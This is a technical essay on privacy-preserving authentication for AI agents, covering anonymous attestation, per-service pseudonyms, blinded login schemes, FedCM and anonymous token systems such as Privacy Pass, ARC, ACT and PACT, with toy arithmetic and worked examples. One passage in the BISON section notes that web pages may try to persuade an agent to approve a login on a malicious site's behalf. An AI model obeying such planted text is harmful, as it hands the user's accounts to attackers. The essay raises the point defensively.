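Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) lets each device have its own secret key and prove to services that it belongs to a group of genuine devices, without showing them anything that identifies it. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of DAA.

To join, the device proves to an issuer that it is genuine, and the issuer gives it a credential tied to the device's secret. The issuer knows who has joined. To attest, the device randomises the credential so that it looks new each time, then uses it to sign the service's nonce and the software measurement. The service checks the signature with one public key that covers the whole group. It learns that some member signed, but not which one. Even if the issuer and the service pool their records, the cryptographic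 data doesn't help them identify the device.

Revocation is harder, since nobody can look up the owner of a signature. In the usual construction, each signature includes a number *b* and a second number computed from it and the device's secret *f*:

```
K = b^f
```

The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out *f* from *b* and *K*. If the device chooses a new random *b* each time, *K* changes too, and services can't match two signatures. There are two ways to revoke a stolen secret:

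- If *f* itself becomes known, for example because the thief publishes it, verifiers can calculate *b^f* for each signature they receive and reject any that matches *K*.
- If verifiers know only that a particular signature came from a compromised device, they can put its values *b′* and *K′* on a list. Every device must then prove, without revealing *f*, that *K′* is not equal to *b′^f* for its own secret. Intel's version of DAA, called EPID, works this way.

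The second method lets verifiers exclude a device they can't identify, but honest devices must prove more as the list grows. If a thief extracts a key and uses it, neither method helps until someone notices.

Services must trust the issuer to admit only genuine devices. Users don't have to trust it to keep its records private, but they depend on it to use one public key for a large group. An issuer could cheat by giving each device its own group, so that every signature would identify the device that made it. Devices should therefore check that everybody receives the same public key, for example by comparing theirs with a public log.

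DAA protects users better than a shared batch key and makes it possible to revoke one device. Yet the industry has largely moved away from it. The web's login standard offered a DAA mode in its first version and deprecated it in the second, according to Bindel and colleagues. Intel's *Attestation services* lists the EPID service as discontinued, and Intel now offers only a method based on ordinary signatures for its SGX technology. One reason, according to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, is that some customers have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy properties. Others didn't want to depend on Intel's servers for each check. These reasons make sense for a company that attests its own servers, but they don't apply to a user whose laptop has to attest to a job board.

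An operator could still use direct anonymous attestation on current hardware by running its own issuer. The issuer would accept ordinary Intel, AMD or TPM evidence when an agent joins, and afterwards the agent would show services only group signatures. Anonymous tokens issued after a device passes attestation work similarly, with simpler cryptography.

### A build that 30 people use

None of this cryptography hides a software measurement that the agent includes in the signed evidence. Ounsworth and Tschofenig warn that software hashes can quickly become unique fingerprints when users can customise the software. Birkholz and colleagues require that the evidence not be unique to a device.

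Suppose an agent runs on two million laptops, all in one DAA group. The user's employer has added a plug-in for the company calendar and installed its own build for 30 employees. The user forgets about this and searches for jobs with it. The logs contain:

```
job board   group signature valid   software=7be2...
airline     group signature valid   software=7be2...   passenger's name
```

The signatures are unlinkable, but only 30 of the two million laptops would have sent this hash. The measurement has therefore revealed 16 bits and reduced the anonymity set to 30. If only one of those 30 people flew to the other city that week, the job board and the airline can make a very good guess at who was looking for work there.

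The user had told the agent to keep the out-of-town job search from the employer. But the employer made the build and knows its hash, so if it ever sees the job board's records, through a breach or a data sale, it will learn that one of its 30 employees is looking for a job in another city, even without the airline's log.

A designer who plays the guessing game with randomly chosen users could easily miss the problem. Nearly all of them have the standard build, so the hash matches whether or not two actions come from the same user, and the observer's advantage is only about 0.00003, far below the example limit of 0.01. But for one of the 30, a match almost never happens by chance, so the advantage is above 0.9999. The referee should therefore run the game separately for the users of each build.

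The best fix is to stop sending the hash to the service. A verifier can compare the hash with a list of approved builds and tell the service only that the build is approved. Alternatively, the agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the service directly that its build is on the list without revealing which one it is. Either way, someone has to review the employer's build before adding it to the list, and few reviewers will do that for 30 people.

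The employer could also load the plug-in after the measurement, so that its laptops send the same hash as everyone else's. The attestation wouldn't cover the plug-in, which could be what copies the clinic's data. Measuring more of an agent's software proves more about what it is running, but fewer people will have the same hash. This trade-off matters more for agents than for login devices, because people customise their agents with their own instructions and tools.

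Standard builds have the same problem for a short time after an update, when only a few hundred users have the new version. If a service insists on exact measurements, the operator can set a minimum number of users, such as FIDO's 100,000, and have the agent withhold the measurement of any build with fewer. People with rare builds would then have to switch to the standard one for tasks like the job search, or do without attestation.

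## Giving each service its own pseudonym

The `user-48213` in Monday's token is one of the easier identifiers to replace, because federated login already has a way to do it. Federated login means signing in to one service with an account at another company, as with "Sign in with Google". The issuer, also called the identity provider, confirms that the user has logged in and can give each service a different identifier for the same person.

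The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* is the standard behind many of these logins. It defines two kinds of `sub` value. A public identifier is the same at every service, while a pairwise identifier (a per-service pseudonym) differs between them. Public identifiers are the default if the issuer doesn't list which kinds it supports, so a designer has to ask for pairwise ones. The standard gives this formula as an example:

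```
sub = SHA-256( sector_identifier || local_account_id || salt )
```

SHA-256 is a common hash function, and `||` means joining the values end to end. The sector identifier is normally the service's domain name. The local account ID is the issuer's own number for the user, and the salt is a random value that only the issuer knows. For the week's errands, with invented and shortened results, the issuer would compute:

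```
SHA-256( clinic.example   || 48213 || salt )  =  a91c...
SHA-256( jobs.example     || 48213 || salt )  =  e07b...
SHA-256( airline.example  || 48213 || salt )  =  3d56...
SHA-256( pharmacy.example || 48213 || salt )  =  c8f2...
```

The clinic gets `a91c` again at the next visit, so it can recognise its patient. But the clinic and the job board can't tell from `a91c` and `e07b` that they have the same user.

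This works only while the salt stays secret. Anyone who obtains it can match the four values by guessing account numbers, as with hashed email addresses. In *Core 8.1*, Dzhuvinov reported seeing developers copy the standard's example formulas literally, and proposed pointing them to HMAC, an established method for combining a hash function with a secret key. An issuer can also store a random value for each pair of user and service, which leaves no formula to attack but creates a table that someone could steal.

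The issuer can still link all of a user's pseudonyms. It has to know the service to compute the pseudonym, so it sees which services the user logs in to and when. If the job board later asks who `e07b` is, the issuer can run its accounts through the formula and answer. W3C's *Federated Credential Management API* (2024) gives the example of someone who uses one account to sign in to a jeweller's site and a site that sells houses. The issuer could use those records to show them advertisements for honeymoons.

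### How an agent can undo the separation

The formula can fail when an agent requests the token. In an ordinary login, the service registers with the issuer, and the sector identifier comes from the service's web address. With an agent, the registered party may be the agent's operator. An issuer that applies the formula unchanged would then compute `SHA-256( operator.example || 48213 || salt )` for all four services and give them the same supposedly pairwise identifier. A tester would notice immediately, because two unrelated test sites would record the same `sub`. The issuer can prevent this by computing the pseudonym from the service that will receive the token, which is named in the `aud` field.

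Testers should also decode every kind of token the agent sends. Agents mostly call APIs with access tokens, like the one in Monday's request, rather than ID tokens. Connect2id's server can put pairwise identifiers in both, according to the company's *Pairwise pseudonymous (encrypted) subject identifiers in ID tokens and access tokens*. If an issuer puts them only in ID tokens, its access tokens may still contain `user-48213`.

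Several services can also share a sector on purpose. The OpenID Foundation allows this for websites under common control, partly so that a company can change its domain names without registering all its users again. If one health company owns both the clinic and the pharmacy, the two may receive the same pseudonym for a user. *BISON* (Heher, More and Heimberger, 2024) reports that Apple derives its pseudonyms from the service's developer account, so two apps from one developer would presumably also receive the same one. Under the OpenID standard, a group that registers this way publishes a file listing its members' web addresses, and a tester who knows where the file is can read it. The designer can then ask the issuer to split any group whose members don't need to share users.

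A group can also form by accident. Curity's *Pairwise Subject Identifiers* warns that clients registered from one template could all get the same sector identifier. Curity's software prevents this by using each client's own ID. But if an agent registers as a new client for every errand, the clinic will see a new patient each time.

Even if the issuer computes the pseudonyms correctly, other values that travel with them can give the user away. Two log entries might look like this:

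```
clinic     sub=a91c  key=m8Yt  email=sam@mail.example  task=551
           iss=https://login.employer.example
job board  sub=e07b  key=m8Yt  email=sam@mail.example  task=551
           iss=https://login.employer.example
```

Issuers often bind a token to one of the agent's keys so that a thief can't use the token alone, but services can link the agent's pseudonyms if it uses the same key with each of them. AAuth has this problem, and so does an older part of OpenID Connect that lets the user's own software act as issuer. In that part of OpenID Connect, the `sub` is a hash of the public key, so an agent that keeps one key has the same identifier at every service.

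The remedy is a separate key for each service. In *OPPID*, Kroschewski, Lehmann and Özbay (2025) describe PrivSSO, a research design that gives each of a user's accounts its own key pair, but they object that the user then has many keys to store and manage. Agent Auth Protocol leaves clients the option of deriving every key from one secret, for instance with HMAC and the service's name. An agent that does this has only one value to back up, but a thief who steals that value gets all the keys.

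Services can match a user's records by email address just as well as by key. If the job board doesn't need the address, the issuer should leave it out of the token. If a service has to send confirmations, the user can give it a forwarding address that no other service has. Apple's login can create one automatically. As in the flight booking, the task ID should be a fresh random value for each service.

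The issuer's name is harder to change. Suppose the employer's login system serves 2,000 of the agent's 50 million users. Its name carries about 14.6 bits of identifying information. If 3,000 of the agent's users searched the job board this week, an average of only about 0.12 other users among them would share that issuer. The name also reveals the user's employer to the job board. For this search, the user should sign in through an issuer with millions of accounts, or not sign in at all.

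An agent can be logged in to a site even if nobody has started a login there. *Single Sign-On Privacy* (Westers, Mayer and Jannett, 2026) describes these hidden logins, which can occur when a user has an open session with the issuer and has used that issuer at the site before. The paper's large-scale study found hidden privacy leaks to be widespread in federated login. An agent that only needs to browse should therefore use a browser profile with no open session at any issuer.

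### Batches of short-lived tokens

A per-service pseudonym still lets the job board link six weeks of a user's searches. If the job board requires a token but the user has no account there, the issuer can use batch issuance to supply, say, 20 single-use tokens, each with its own random `sub` and its own key.

The tokens can leave out the job board's name. To prevent the job board from reusing a token elsewhere, the agent can use the token's key to sign a message each time it presents the token. The message contains the service's name and a fresh number from the service. BrowserID, a discontinued Mozilla login system, worked similarly: its issuer certified a temporary key, and the user's browser used that key to sign the site's name. This kept the site's name from the issuer, but BrowserID gave every site the same email address for the user.

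A token's expiry time can help services track its user. If every token expires exactly 24 hours after issue, a service can work out the second it was issued. If 50 million users each collect one batch a day, at times spread evenly over the day, only about 580 of them share any given second. If the issuer instead rounds the expiry to the end of the day, everyone who collected a batch that day has the same value.

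Batches have two drawbacks. The issuer can still identify the user if it colludes with the job board, as with any batch issuance, and one person can now appear as 20 different people. Heher and colleagues reject designs that let users choose among several pseudonyms at one service because a service that can't tell its users apart may demand a phone number or an identity document. That would be worse for privacy than a stable pseudonym.

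### Computing a pseudonym without knowing the service

Several research designs let an issuer compute a different pseudonym for each service without knowing which service it is computing for. They do this by blinding, which means disguising a value with a random number that the user's software can later remove. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a version, *UPPRESSO*, that runs in ordinary browsers.

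In this example with small numbers, every result wraps around at 101, so 101 becomes 0 and 105 becomes 4. The job board's public number is 7 and the clinic's is 10. The issuer has a secret number for the user, 12, which it never sends to anyone.

1. The job board's login page gives the browser a certificate, signed by the issuer, that contains the number 7 and the job board's web address. A script in the browser checks it.
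2. The script picks a random number, 5, and sends the issuer 5 × 7 = 35.
3. The issuer checks the user's login and multiplies 35 by 12. The result, 420, wraps around to 16. It signs a token containing 35 and 16.
4. The browser passes the token and the random number 5 to the job board.
5. The job board checks the signature and divides 16 by 5. With wrap-around, that means multiplying by 81, because 5 × 81 wraps around to 1. The result is 84.

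The random number has cancelled out, since 84 is 12 × 7. If the script picks 9 next week, the issuer sees 63 and returns 49, but the job board still gets 84. The clinic always gets 12 × 10, which wraps around to 19.

The issuer can't tell from the 35 which service the user is visiting, because any service's number could have produced 35 with the right random number. The clinic's number, for example, would have produced it if the script had picked 54.

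With numbers this small, the job board could find the user's secret number by dividing 84 by 7. Guo and colleagues therefore do the arithmetic on an elliptic curve, where that division is infeasible, just as it is infeasible to find a device's secret in direct anonymous attestation. Two services that pool their pseudonyms also can't match them without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

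Guo and colleagues timed 1,000 logins with a browser on a PC and the other parties on cloud servers, leaving out the time users spend on passwords and consent screens. A first login with their system took 372 milliseconds on average, against 222 for a system with ordinary pairwise identifiers. Later logins took 318 against 219. Part of the difference comes from the 134-kilobyte script that the browser has to download. SPRESSO, an earlier design that hides the service from the issuer but not the user from the services, took 605 milliseconds for a first login and 576 for later ones. An extra tenth of a second matters little to a person, and even less to an agent that may spend minutes on an errand.

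The arithmetic is fast. BISON, the design by Heher and colleagues, uses the same kind of blinding, and its whole calculation took about 3 milliseconds on an office laptop.

Kroschewski and colleagues raise a more serious objection to UPPRESSO, which relies on the user's side to check that a service has registered with the issuer. A dishonest user could therefore obtain logins for a site that the issuer never approved. They also say that Guo and colleagues don't detail how the final token is tied to one service. In their own protocol, OPPID, the service proves to the issuer that it has registered, without revealing which service it is. The issuer can then refuse any service that can't prove this. This takes each party 2 to 12 milliseconds. The delay seems worthwhile for agents, because an issuer has little reason to trust checks made by software that anyone can modify.

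None of these three designs meets the requirement that the job board and the issuer be unable to trace a search together. Heher and colleagues explain that if the job board gives the issuer a pseudonym, the issuer can impersonate each of its users in turn, compute the pseudonym that user would have at the job board, and stop when it finds a match. Even at the full 3 milliseconds per user, one laptop could test 50 million accounts in about 42 hours. The same attack works on any scheme in which the pseudonym stays stable and the user's side keeps no secret of its own. Pseudonyms derived from anonymous credentials avoid the attack by adding such a secret, which the user has to store and back up.

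Blinding also leaves other ways to track users. Guo and colleagues assume that users never agree to put an email address or phone number in a token, and they don't consider tracking through network traffic. An issuer and a service that compare timestamps may be able to match a login by its timing.

### What FedCM hides

Browser makers have so far adopted a weaker protection, Federated Credential Management (FedCM), which places the browser between the service and the issuer. When a user visits the job board, the browser requests the user's accounts from the issuer without naming the job board, and lists them in its own dialog. Until the user agrees to sign in, the job board shouldn't learn who the user is, and the issuer shouldn't learn which site they are on.

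W3C's draft describes two ways around this. A site could put its own address into the link from which the browser fetches the issuer's settings. FedCM prevents this by requiring the issuer to list its settings file at a fixed location. A site could also tell the issuer exactly when it called FedCM, and the issuer could look for a request from a logged-in user at that moment. If the issuer then returned an empty list of accounts, the user might never see a dialog. Google's *FedCM updates* describes a signal, introduced in Chrome 120 partly to deal with this silent version of the attack, that tells the browser when users log in to or out of an issuer.

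FedCM hides very little once the user agrees. The issuer learns which service the user has chosen, and the services may receive the same email address unless the issuer gives each one a separate identifier. In a W3C design review, Beeman (2025) wrote that granting access opens a channel between the service and the issuer that lets them link the user across sites from then on. The draft mentions cryptographic schemes that keep the service's name from the issuer but doesn't adopt them.

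Google has tried to go further. Goto (2024), in *Intent To Prototype*, announced work on a version of FedCM that would keep issuers from tracking users, and warned that tens of thousands of websites would have to change their software. By September 2025 the project had narrowed to verifying email addresses and was moving out of FedCM. Firefox's developers, whom Goto quotes, also wanted a more private option, but saw benefits in telling the issuer about each login, because the issuer can then show users where their account has been active and block malicious services. A scheme that hides logins from the issuer has to provide these benefits some other way. For example, the browser could keep the list of logins, and OPPID lets the issuer exclude unregistered services.

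*Intent to Experiment* (Goto, 2026) proposed FedCM extensions that would let browsers with built-in agents log users in to websites. Limited support for FedCM is still a concern. In *Broaden FedCM Engagement*, a draft from W3C's architecture group, Yasskin and Flanagan call for more browser makers and developers to help design it.

### When the operator holds the pseudonyms

UPPRESSO and BISON rely on user-side software to pick the random number and keep it from the issuer. With a hosted agent, that software runs on the operator's servers. The operator knows the service, the random number and the resulting pseudonym, so it can list every pseudonym the user has.

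MISO, a login system described by Guo and colleagues, has a similar weakness. A separate server called a mixer computes the pseudonyms. The issuer and the services can't link a user's logins even if they collude, but the mixer can track every login. The operator of a hosted agent has even more information than the mixer, because it also sees the pages the agent visits.

Blinding the issuer is still useful if the issuer and the operator are different companies, because then only the operator has a record of all the visits. If one company is both, blinding achieves almost nothing, and the designer may as well use the simple hash formula. Blinding has its full benefit when the agent runs on the user's own device and neither company sees the record.

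A hosted operator already knows which services its users visit, but keeping a list of their pseudonyms can leave those visits exposed for longer. Suppose the operator deletes its browsing records after 30 days but keeps a table showing that the clinic's `a91c` and the job board's `e07b` are the same user. Years later, a thief who has that table and both services' logs can still join the logs exactly. The deletion rule should therefore cover pseudonyms and per-service keys as well as page visits.

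The operator doesn't need such a table to log users in. The hash formula, UPPRESSO and BISON each produce the same pseudonym at every login to a service, so nobody has to store it on the user's side. The user's phone can derive the keys from a secret it holds, and on Monday give the agent only the clinic's key. The operator could keep a copy of that key, but if it doesn't, a breach would expose much less.

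The user also loses a safeguard when an agent takes over the login. In BISON, the browser has to confirm that a site is entitled to the pseudonym it requests. Without this check, a malicious site can pass on the clinic's login request, collect the response and enter the clinic's site as the user. An agent reads pages written by strangers, some of whom will try to persuade it to approve a login. The check should therefore run in ordinary browser code that compares the site's verified address with the request and that the language model can't override.

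## Replacing user handles with anonymous tokens

A per-service pseudonym suits the clinic, which has to recognise its patient. The job board needs to know much less. Before it answers a search, it may want to know that a real customer is behind the agent, and that the agent isn't one of 10,000 copies downloading every listing. Someone else can check both in advance, so the agent only has to prove that it passed.

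Single-use tokens issued in batches would stop the job board from tracking users, unless it colludes with the issuer, which can recognise the tokens. Anonymous tokens prevent this because the issuer signs them without seeing them.

### The four roles in Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the IETF's design for such tokens. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, also known as RFC 9576, divide the work among four roles. A companion document, RFC 9578, defines the messages for issuing tokens. For Tuesday's job search, the roles might look like this:

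| Role | Who plays it | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The agent | Everything |
| Attester | The operator | Which account wants tokens, and how many |
| Issuer | A company whose tokens the job board accepts | That an approved client wants a token |
| Service (the "origin") | The job board | That the token is valid, plus the search and the network address |

1. The agent asks for a page of listings. The job board replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
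2. The operator checks that the user has an account in good standing and has had fewer than, say, 100 tokens this hour.
3. The agent picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, usually through the operator.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The agent sends the number and signature to the job board. The job board checks the signature with the issuer's public key, then checks that nobody has spent this number before.

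An attester can set a CAPTCHA or check a device's attestation token instead of using account logins, and the job board won't see that evidence.

Davidson and colleagues want the job board to be unable to match a token to the moment it was issued, even if the issuer and the attester help. That would satisfy the requirement that the job board and the issuer may not trace a search to the user's account. The requirement is harder to meet if one company plays every role except the client, as in the first deployment. The signature still prevents the company from matching the tokens themselves, but the company sees tokens being both issued and spent, so it can compare times and network addresses. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise such a company not to use checks that identify the user, such as a login, and to separate issuing from spending by time or by an anonymising network.

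### A blind signature in small numbers

Steps 3 and 4 use a cryptographic tool called a blind signature. The most widely used version relies on RSA, a common signature method. In this example, the issuer's public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, and its private key is 27. All results wrap around at 55, so 56 becomes 1. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power 27. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and seeing whether the result is the original number.

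The agent wants a signature on 7 and picks 3 as its random blinding factor:

```
agent sends         7 × 3³  = 189     ->  24
issuer returns      24²⁷              ->  29
agent unblinds      29 ÷ 3            ->  28
job board checks    28³     = 21,952  ->   7
```

The third line works because raising a number to the power 27 undoes cubing. The issuer's calculation turns the 3³ back into a plain 3, and the agent can divide that out. (With wrap-around, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 wraps around to 1.)

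The job board now has 7 and 28, while the issuer has a record of 24 and 29. If the two companies combine their records, the issuer could try to work out whether its 24 was a disguised 7, but it could equally have been a disguised 2. With a blinding factor of 23, the number 2 becomes 24, and the issuer's reply of 29 unblinds to 18, which is a valid signature on 2. For each of the 40 numbers that the agent could use here, exactly one blinding factor produces 24. If the agent chose its factor at random, the issuer's record fits all 40 equally well.

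More computing power wouldn't help the issuer work out which user a token belongs to, because its record doesn't contain that information. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that users' anonymity would therefore survive quantum computers, although an attacker with one could forge tokens.

Anyone can see that 55 is 5 × 11 and work out the private key from that. A typical real key instead uses a number of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

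### Deployment so far

Websites behind Cloudflare have been able to accept these tokens since 2019. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that the company's systems now handle billions of tokens a day, mainly for privacy relays, which hide a user's network address from websites. Apple calls them Private Access Tokens and has used them since 2022 to spare its customers CAPTCHAs. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) lists other uses, including private searches on the search engine Kagi and Apple's cloud service for AI requests.

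So the cryptography works at a very large scale. But most of that traffic comes from a few companies that agreed in advance whose tokens to accept, so it is little evidence of how well tokens would work for agents that visit thousands of unrelated sites. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* documentation describes production uses for rate limiting as still in development.

Cloudflare names several limits that matter for agents. Each token can be used only once, so an agent that makes 1,000 requests needs 1,000 tokens. Nobody can withdraw tokens once the issuer has handed them out. If the agent gets 100 tokens and uses the first to attack the job board, the job board can refuse that request but can't recognise the other 99. Services also can't report that an issuer's tokens often come from abusers, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust.

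A quota for each service is difficult too. If the operator allows 100 tokens an hour, the user can spend all of them at the job board. The agent can't safely spend one token at two services either, because both services would see the same number.

### Counting visits with Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the agent contacts the issuer once and then makes its own single-use tokens, up to a fixed limit. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, set out the method. The credential contains a secret number that the issuer signs without seeing. At each visit the agent computes a tag from that secret:

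```
tag = context number ÷ (secret + counter)
```

The context number comes from a hash of details such as the service's name and the date. The counter starts at 0 and must stay below the limit. The agent also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the formula with a secret from a genuine credential.

Suppose the limit is three visits a day at each service, the secret is 12, and results wrap around at 101, as in the earlier UPPRESSO example. The job board's context number on Tuesday is 7, and the airline's on Wednesday is 10.

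| Counter | Tag at the job board | Tag at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 ÷ 12 → 9 | 10 ÷ 12 → 85 |
| 1 | 7 ÷ 13 → 86 | 10 ÷ 13 → 94 |
| 2 | 7 ÷ 14 → 51 | 10 ÷ 14 → 44 |

(The first entry is 9 because 9 × 12 = 108, which wraps around to 7.)

For a fourth search on Tuesday, the agent would have to send 9, 86 or 51 again, and the job board would refuse the repeated tag. The job board therefore enforces its quota without learning that the three searches came from one user. The airline's tags match none of the job board's. The agent can also make all three searches at once, since no tag depends on an earlier visit.

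With numbers this small, however, the job board can reverse the division. It divides 7 by each tag and gets 12, 13 and 14, which are consecutive. The airline gets the same three numbers. Real ARC uses an elliptic curve, where ordinary computers can't do this, but Patton explained in May 2026 that a quantum computer could. Services that kept their logs could then link visits from years before. Patton also presented a replacement formula that would resist this attack, but its computation grows in proportion to the limit, so it suits only small limits.

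On 22 July, the IETF's Privacy Pass working group stopped work on ARC because it had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. The group's drafts, including Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), expired on 3 September. ARC is now a poor basis for a new delegation scheme, though other designs still use the idea of a separate tag for each service and period.

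### Spending a hidden balance with Anonymous Credit Tokens

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card whose balance only the holder can see. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys 1,000 credits and makes a request that costs 50. The customer's software reveals the token's random serial number and proves that the token holds at least 50 credits, without revealing how many. The service records the serial number so that nobody can use it again. It then signs a new token worth 950 credits without seeing the new token's serial number.

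The service can subtract 50 from a balance it can't read because the arithmetic also works on disguised numbers. To prove that the result isn't negative, the customer's software shows that the result fits into a fixed number of binary digits. Ten digits can hold any balance up to 1,023. A negative balance would wrap around to a very large number that doesn't fit.

If the job board charges one credit per search, its log for Tuesday might read:

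```
serial=83d1  cost=1  enough credit
serial=f40a  cost=1  enough credit
serial=2c97  cost=1  enough credit
```

These lines could have come from one user or from three. When a user's credits run out, the agent can't produce the proof, and the job board rejects its request.

ACT also lets services withdraw access. If the agent starts guessing other people's passwords, the job board can accept its old token without returning a new one for the remaining balance. It can also charge more for suspicious requests.

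An agent can use each token for only one request at a time, since it has to wait for its change. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* presents this as an advantage, because it lets services limit simultaneous requests. An agent that wants to open ten listings at once would have to open them one after another or hold several tokens. A dropped connection can also lose the agent's change, which may be worth hundreds of credits, so Schlesinger and Katz require issuers to let the agent fetch a lost reply.

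Only a party with the issuer's private key can check an ACT or ARC credential. A job board can check the credentials it issues itself, but Cloudflare points out that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare.

Unlike ARC, ACT keeps old visits unlinkable even against a quantum computer. According to Schlesinger's slides, Cloudflare and Google are exploring it for limiting AI agents. ACT isn't a standard yet. The February 2026 draft by Schlesinger and Katz and its companion, Schlesinger and Meunier's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), are individual proposals that expire on 17 August. Meunier continued part of the work that month in *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (2026), a draft on how a service returns updated state to a client that spends a token.

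Cloudflare measured the cost of the main options in its own test software. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results are:

| Method | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 812 KB |
| VOPRF tokens, issued in one batch | 99 ms | 57 ms | 160 KB |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 289 KB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 KB |

A VOPRF is a faster alternative to a blind RSA signature, but only the holder of the issuer's private key can check the token. By these figures, ACT puts the most load on whoever checks the token. Still, 1.8 milliseconds and 2 kilobytes per request are small compared with the time and data needed to load most web pages. Developers would choose ACT because they need to withdraw access or change a quota.

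### Private Access Control Tokens

Neither ARC nor ACT gives services feedback on an issuer's quality. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a larger design by browser makers and Cloudflare, is meant to provide it. PACT is separate from Apple's similarly named Private Access Tokens, which Mozilla criticises for tying web access to approved hardware. PACT would accept anything that an attacker can't cheaply get in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an old account.

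Suppose the user pays for a VPN. The job search would then go as follows:

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor". It gives the user's software a few "Endorsements", which are anonymous tokens saying that the company vouches for their holder.
2. On the first visit to the job board, the agent spends an Endorsement. It proves that some Anchor on the job board's list issued it, without revealing which.
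3. The job board acts as its own "Moderator" and returns a "Credential" with a starting balance.
4. On later visits, the agent shows the Credential. The job board can raise or lower the balance without seeing it, much as in ACT.

Several sites can also share one Moderator. Bad behaviour at one site then reduces the agent's access at all of them, although no site can tell which visits came from the same agent.

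The job board can't see which Anchor let in an abuser, so Mozilla proposes to score Anchors by multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a total from encrypted pieces of data and none of them can read an individual entry. The agent would include its Anchor's name in encrypted form, and the job board would learn roughly what share of abuse came through each Anchor. Hiding the Anchor also means that the job board has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, because a larger one for customers of a strict Anchor would reveal which Anchor they used. In practice, the weakest Anchor on the list determines how large that balance can be.

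An agent can carry its user's Credentials, or its operator can become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. Galilee, Papper and Galloni's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes the first arrangement, in which a site that already knows the user issues the tokens and the agent shows them elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* objects that PACT doesn't cover agents with no human behind them. That seems too strong, since an operator acting as an Anchor could vouch for those agents too, though each site would have to decide whether to accept that Anchor.

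PACT is at an early stage. Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants at a workshop in May made reducing friction for users their top priority and agreed that this includes supporting browser-based AI agents. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced the project on 22 June. Two weeks later, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) submitted a first individual draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, to the IETF, along with *MoLE Protocols* (2026), which defines the cryptography. Mozilla gives no measurements of the whole system's overhead and says the system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

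*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) already applies these ideas to web agents. The April version used ARC, but by July a new version by Rescorla and Barnes (2026) had switched to MoLE with ACT. A general zero-knowledge proof is slow, so the agent would use one only to obtain a Credential from each Moderator, and would then use the faster ACT proof. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that such a scheme can limit an agent's requests but can't support block lists of named agents or audits of what one agent did.

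### An issuer with a separate key for each user

An issuer can undo all of this by signing each user's tokens with a different key. The blind signature still hides the number 7, but the job board has to try the issuer's public keys to check the token, and the one that works identifies the user. The issuer needs only two keys to track one person, one for that person and one for everybody else.

As with direct anonymous attestation, the remedy is to compare keys with a public log. A tester with two accounts can easily miss the attack, because an issuer tracking someone else would give both accounts the ordinary key. Hosted agents have a small advantage because the operator can fetch the key once and use it for all its users. The issuer then can't single out a user unless the operator helps.

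Even when an issuer changes its keys honestly, the changes divide users into groups. If the issuer replaces its key every day and accepts old tokens for a week, each token reveals the day it was issued. Davidson and colleagues still recommend changing keys regularly, since a stolen key does more damage the longer it stays valid.

The same attack is also possible through the context value in each ACT token. The agent reveals this value whenever it spends credits, and the token it receives as change has the same value. An issuer that gives each user a different value can therefore link every payment in the chain. Schlesinger and Katz require services that want full unlinkability to use the same value for everyone in a given context, such as the current week.

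### Small issuers and revealing ones

A token hides its user only among the people who could have received one. Suppose a heart patients' association issues tokens to vouch for its 200 members online. If a member's agent uses one at a job board, the job board learns that the person is one of the 200 members and probably has a heart condition. A CAPTCHA would have revealed neither fact, so the user would have been better off with one even though the cryptography worked.

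A service can also learn about a user by asking for tokens from many issuers in turn and seeing which ones the user can provide. Ten of these yes-or-no answers can separate users into as many as 1,024 groups. Davidson and colleagues advise clients to limit how many issuers they use at each service.

PACT hides the user's Anchor among those on the job board's list, but Rescorla and Barnes warn that a site could show different lists to different visitors. If the site offers someone a list that includes the patients' association and then one that doesn't, the agent's two responses may reveal whether the association is that person's Anchor. The agent should accept only a list that the site has published for everyone.

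If an issuer serves only one website, a token request reveals to the attester which website the user is visiting, even though the attester can't read the challenge.

### Tokens spent right after issue

If the agent redeems a token two seconds after fetching it, the issuer and the job board can compare timestamps. An issuer that signs 100,000 tokens a day, spread evenly, signs about 1.2 per second. Only two or three requests would fall within those two seconds, and the operator knows which accounts made them.

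To avoid being linked by timing, the agent can collect tokens well in advance, perhaps overnight, and spend them at unrelated times. The job board can prevent advance collection by putting a fresh random value in its challenge, since the agent then has to obtain a token made for that challenge. A service that wants to protect its visitors should leave the value out.

But stored tokens are easier to abuse. A thousand people could each collect their quota and give it to one scraper, which Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack. Limiting how many tokens each account can collect makes this harder but doesn't stop it. For a job board, a few hoarders probably do less harm than a record of who is looking for work.

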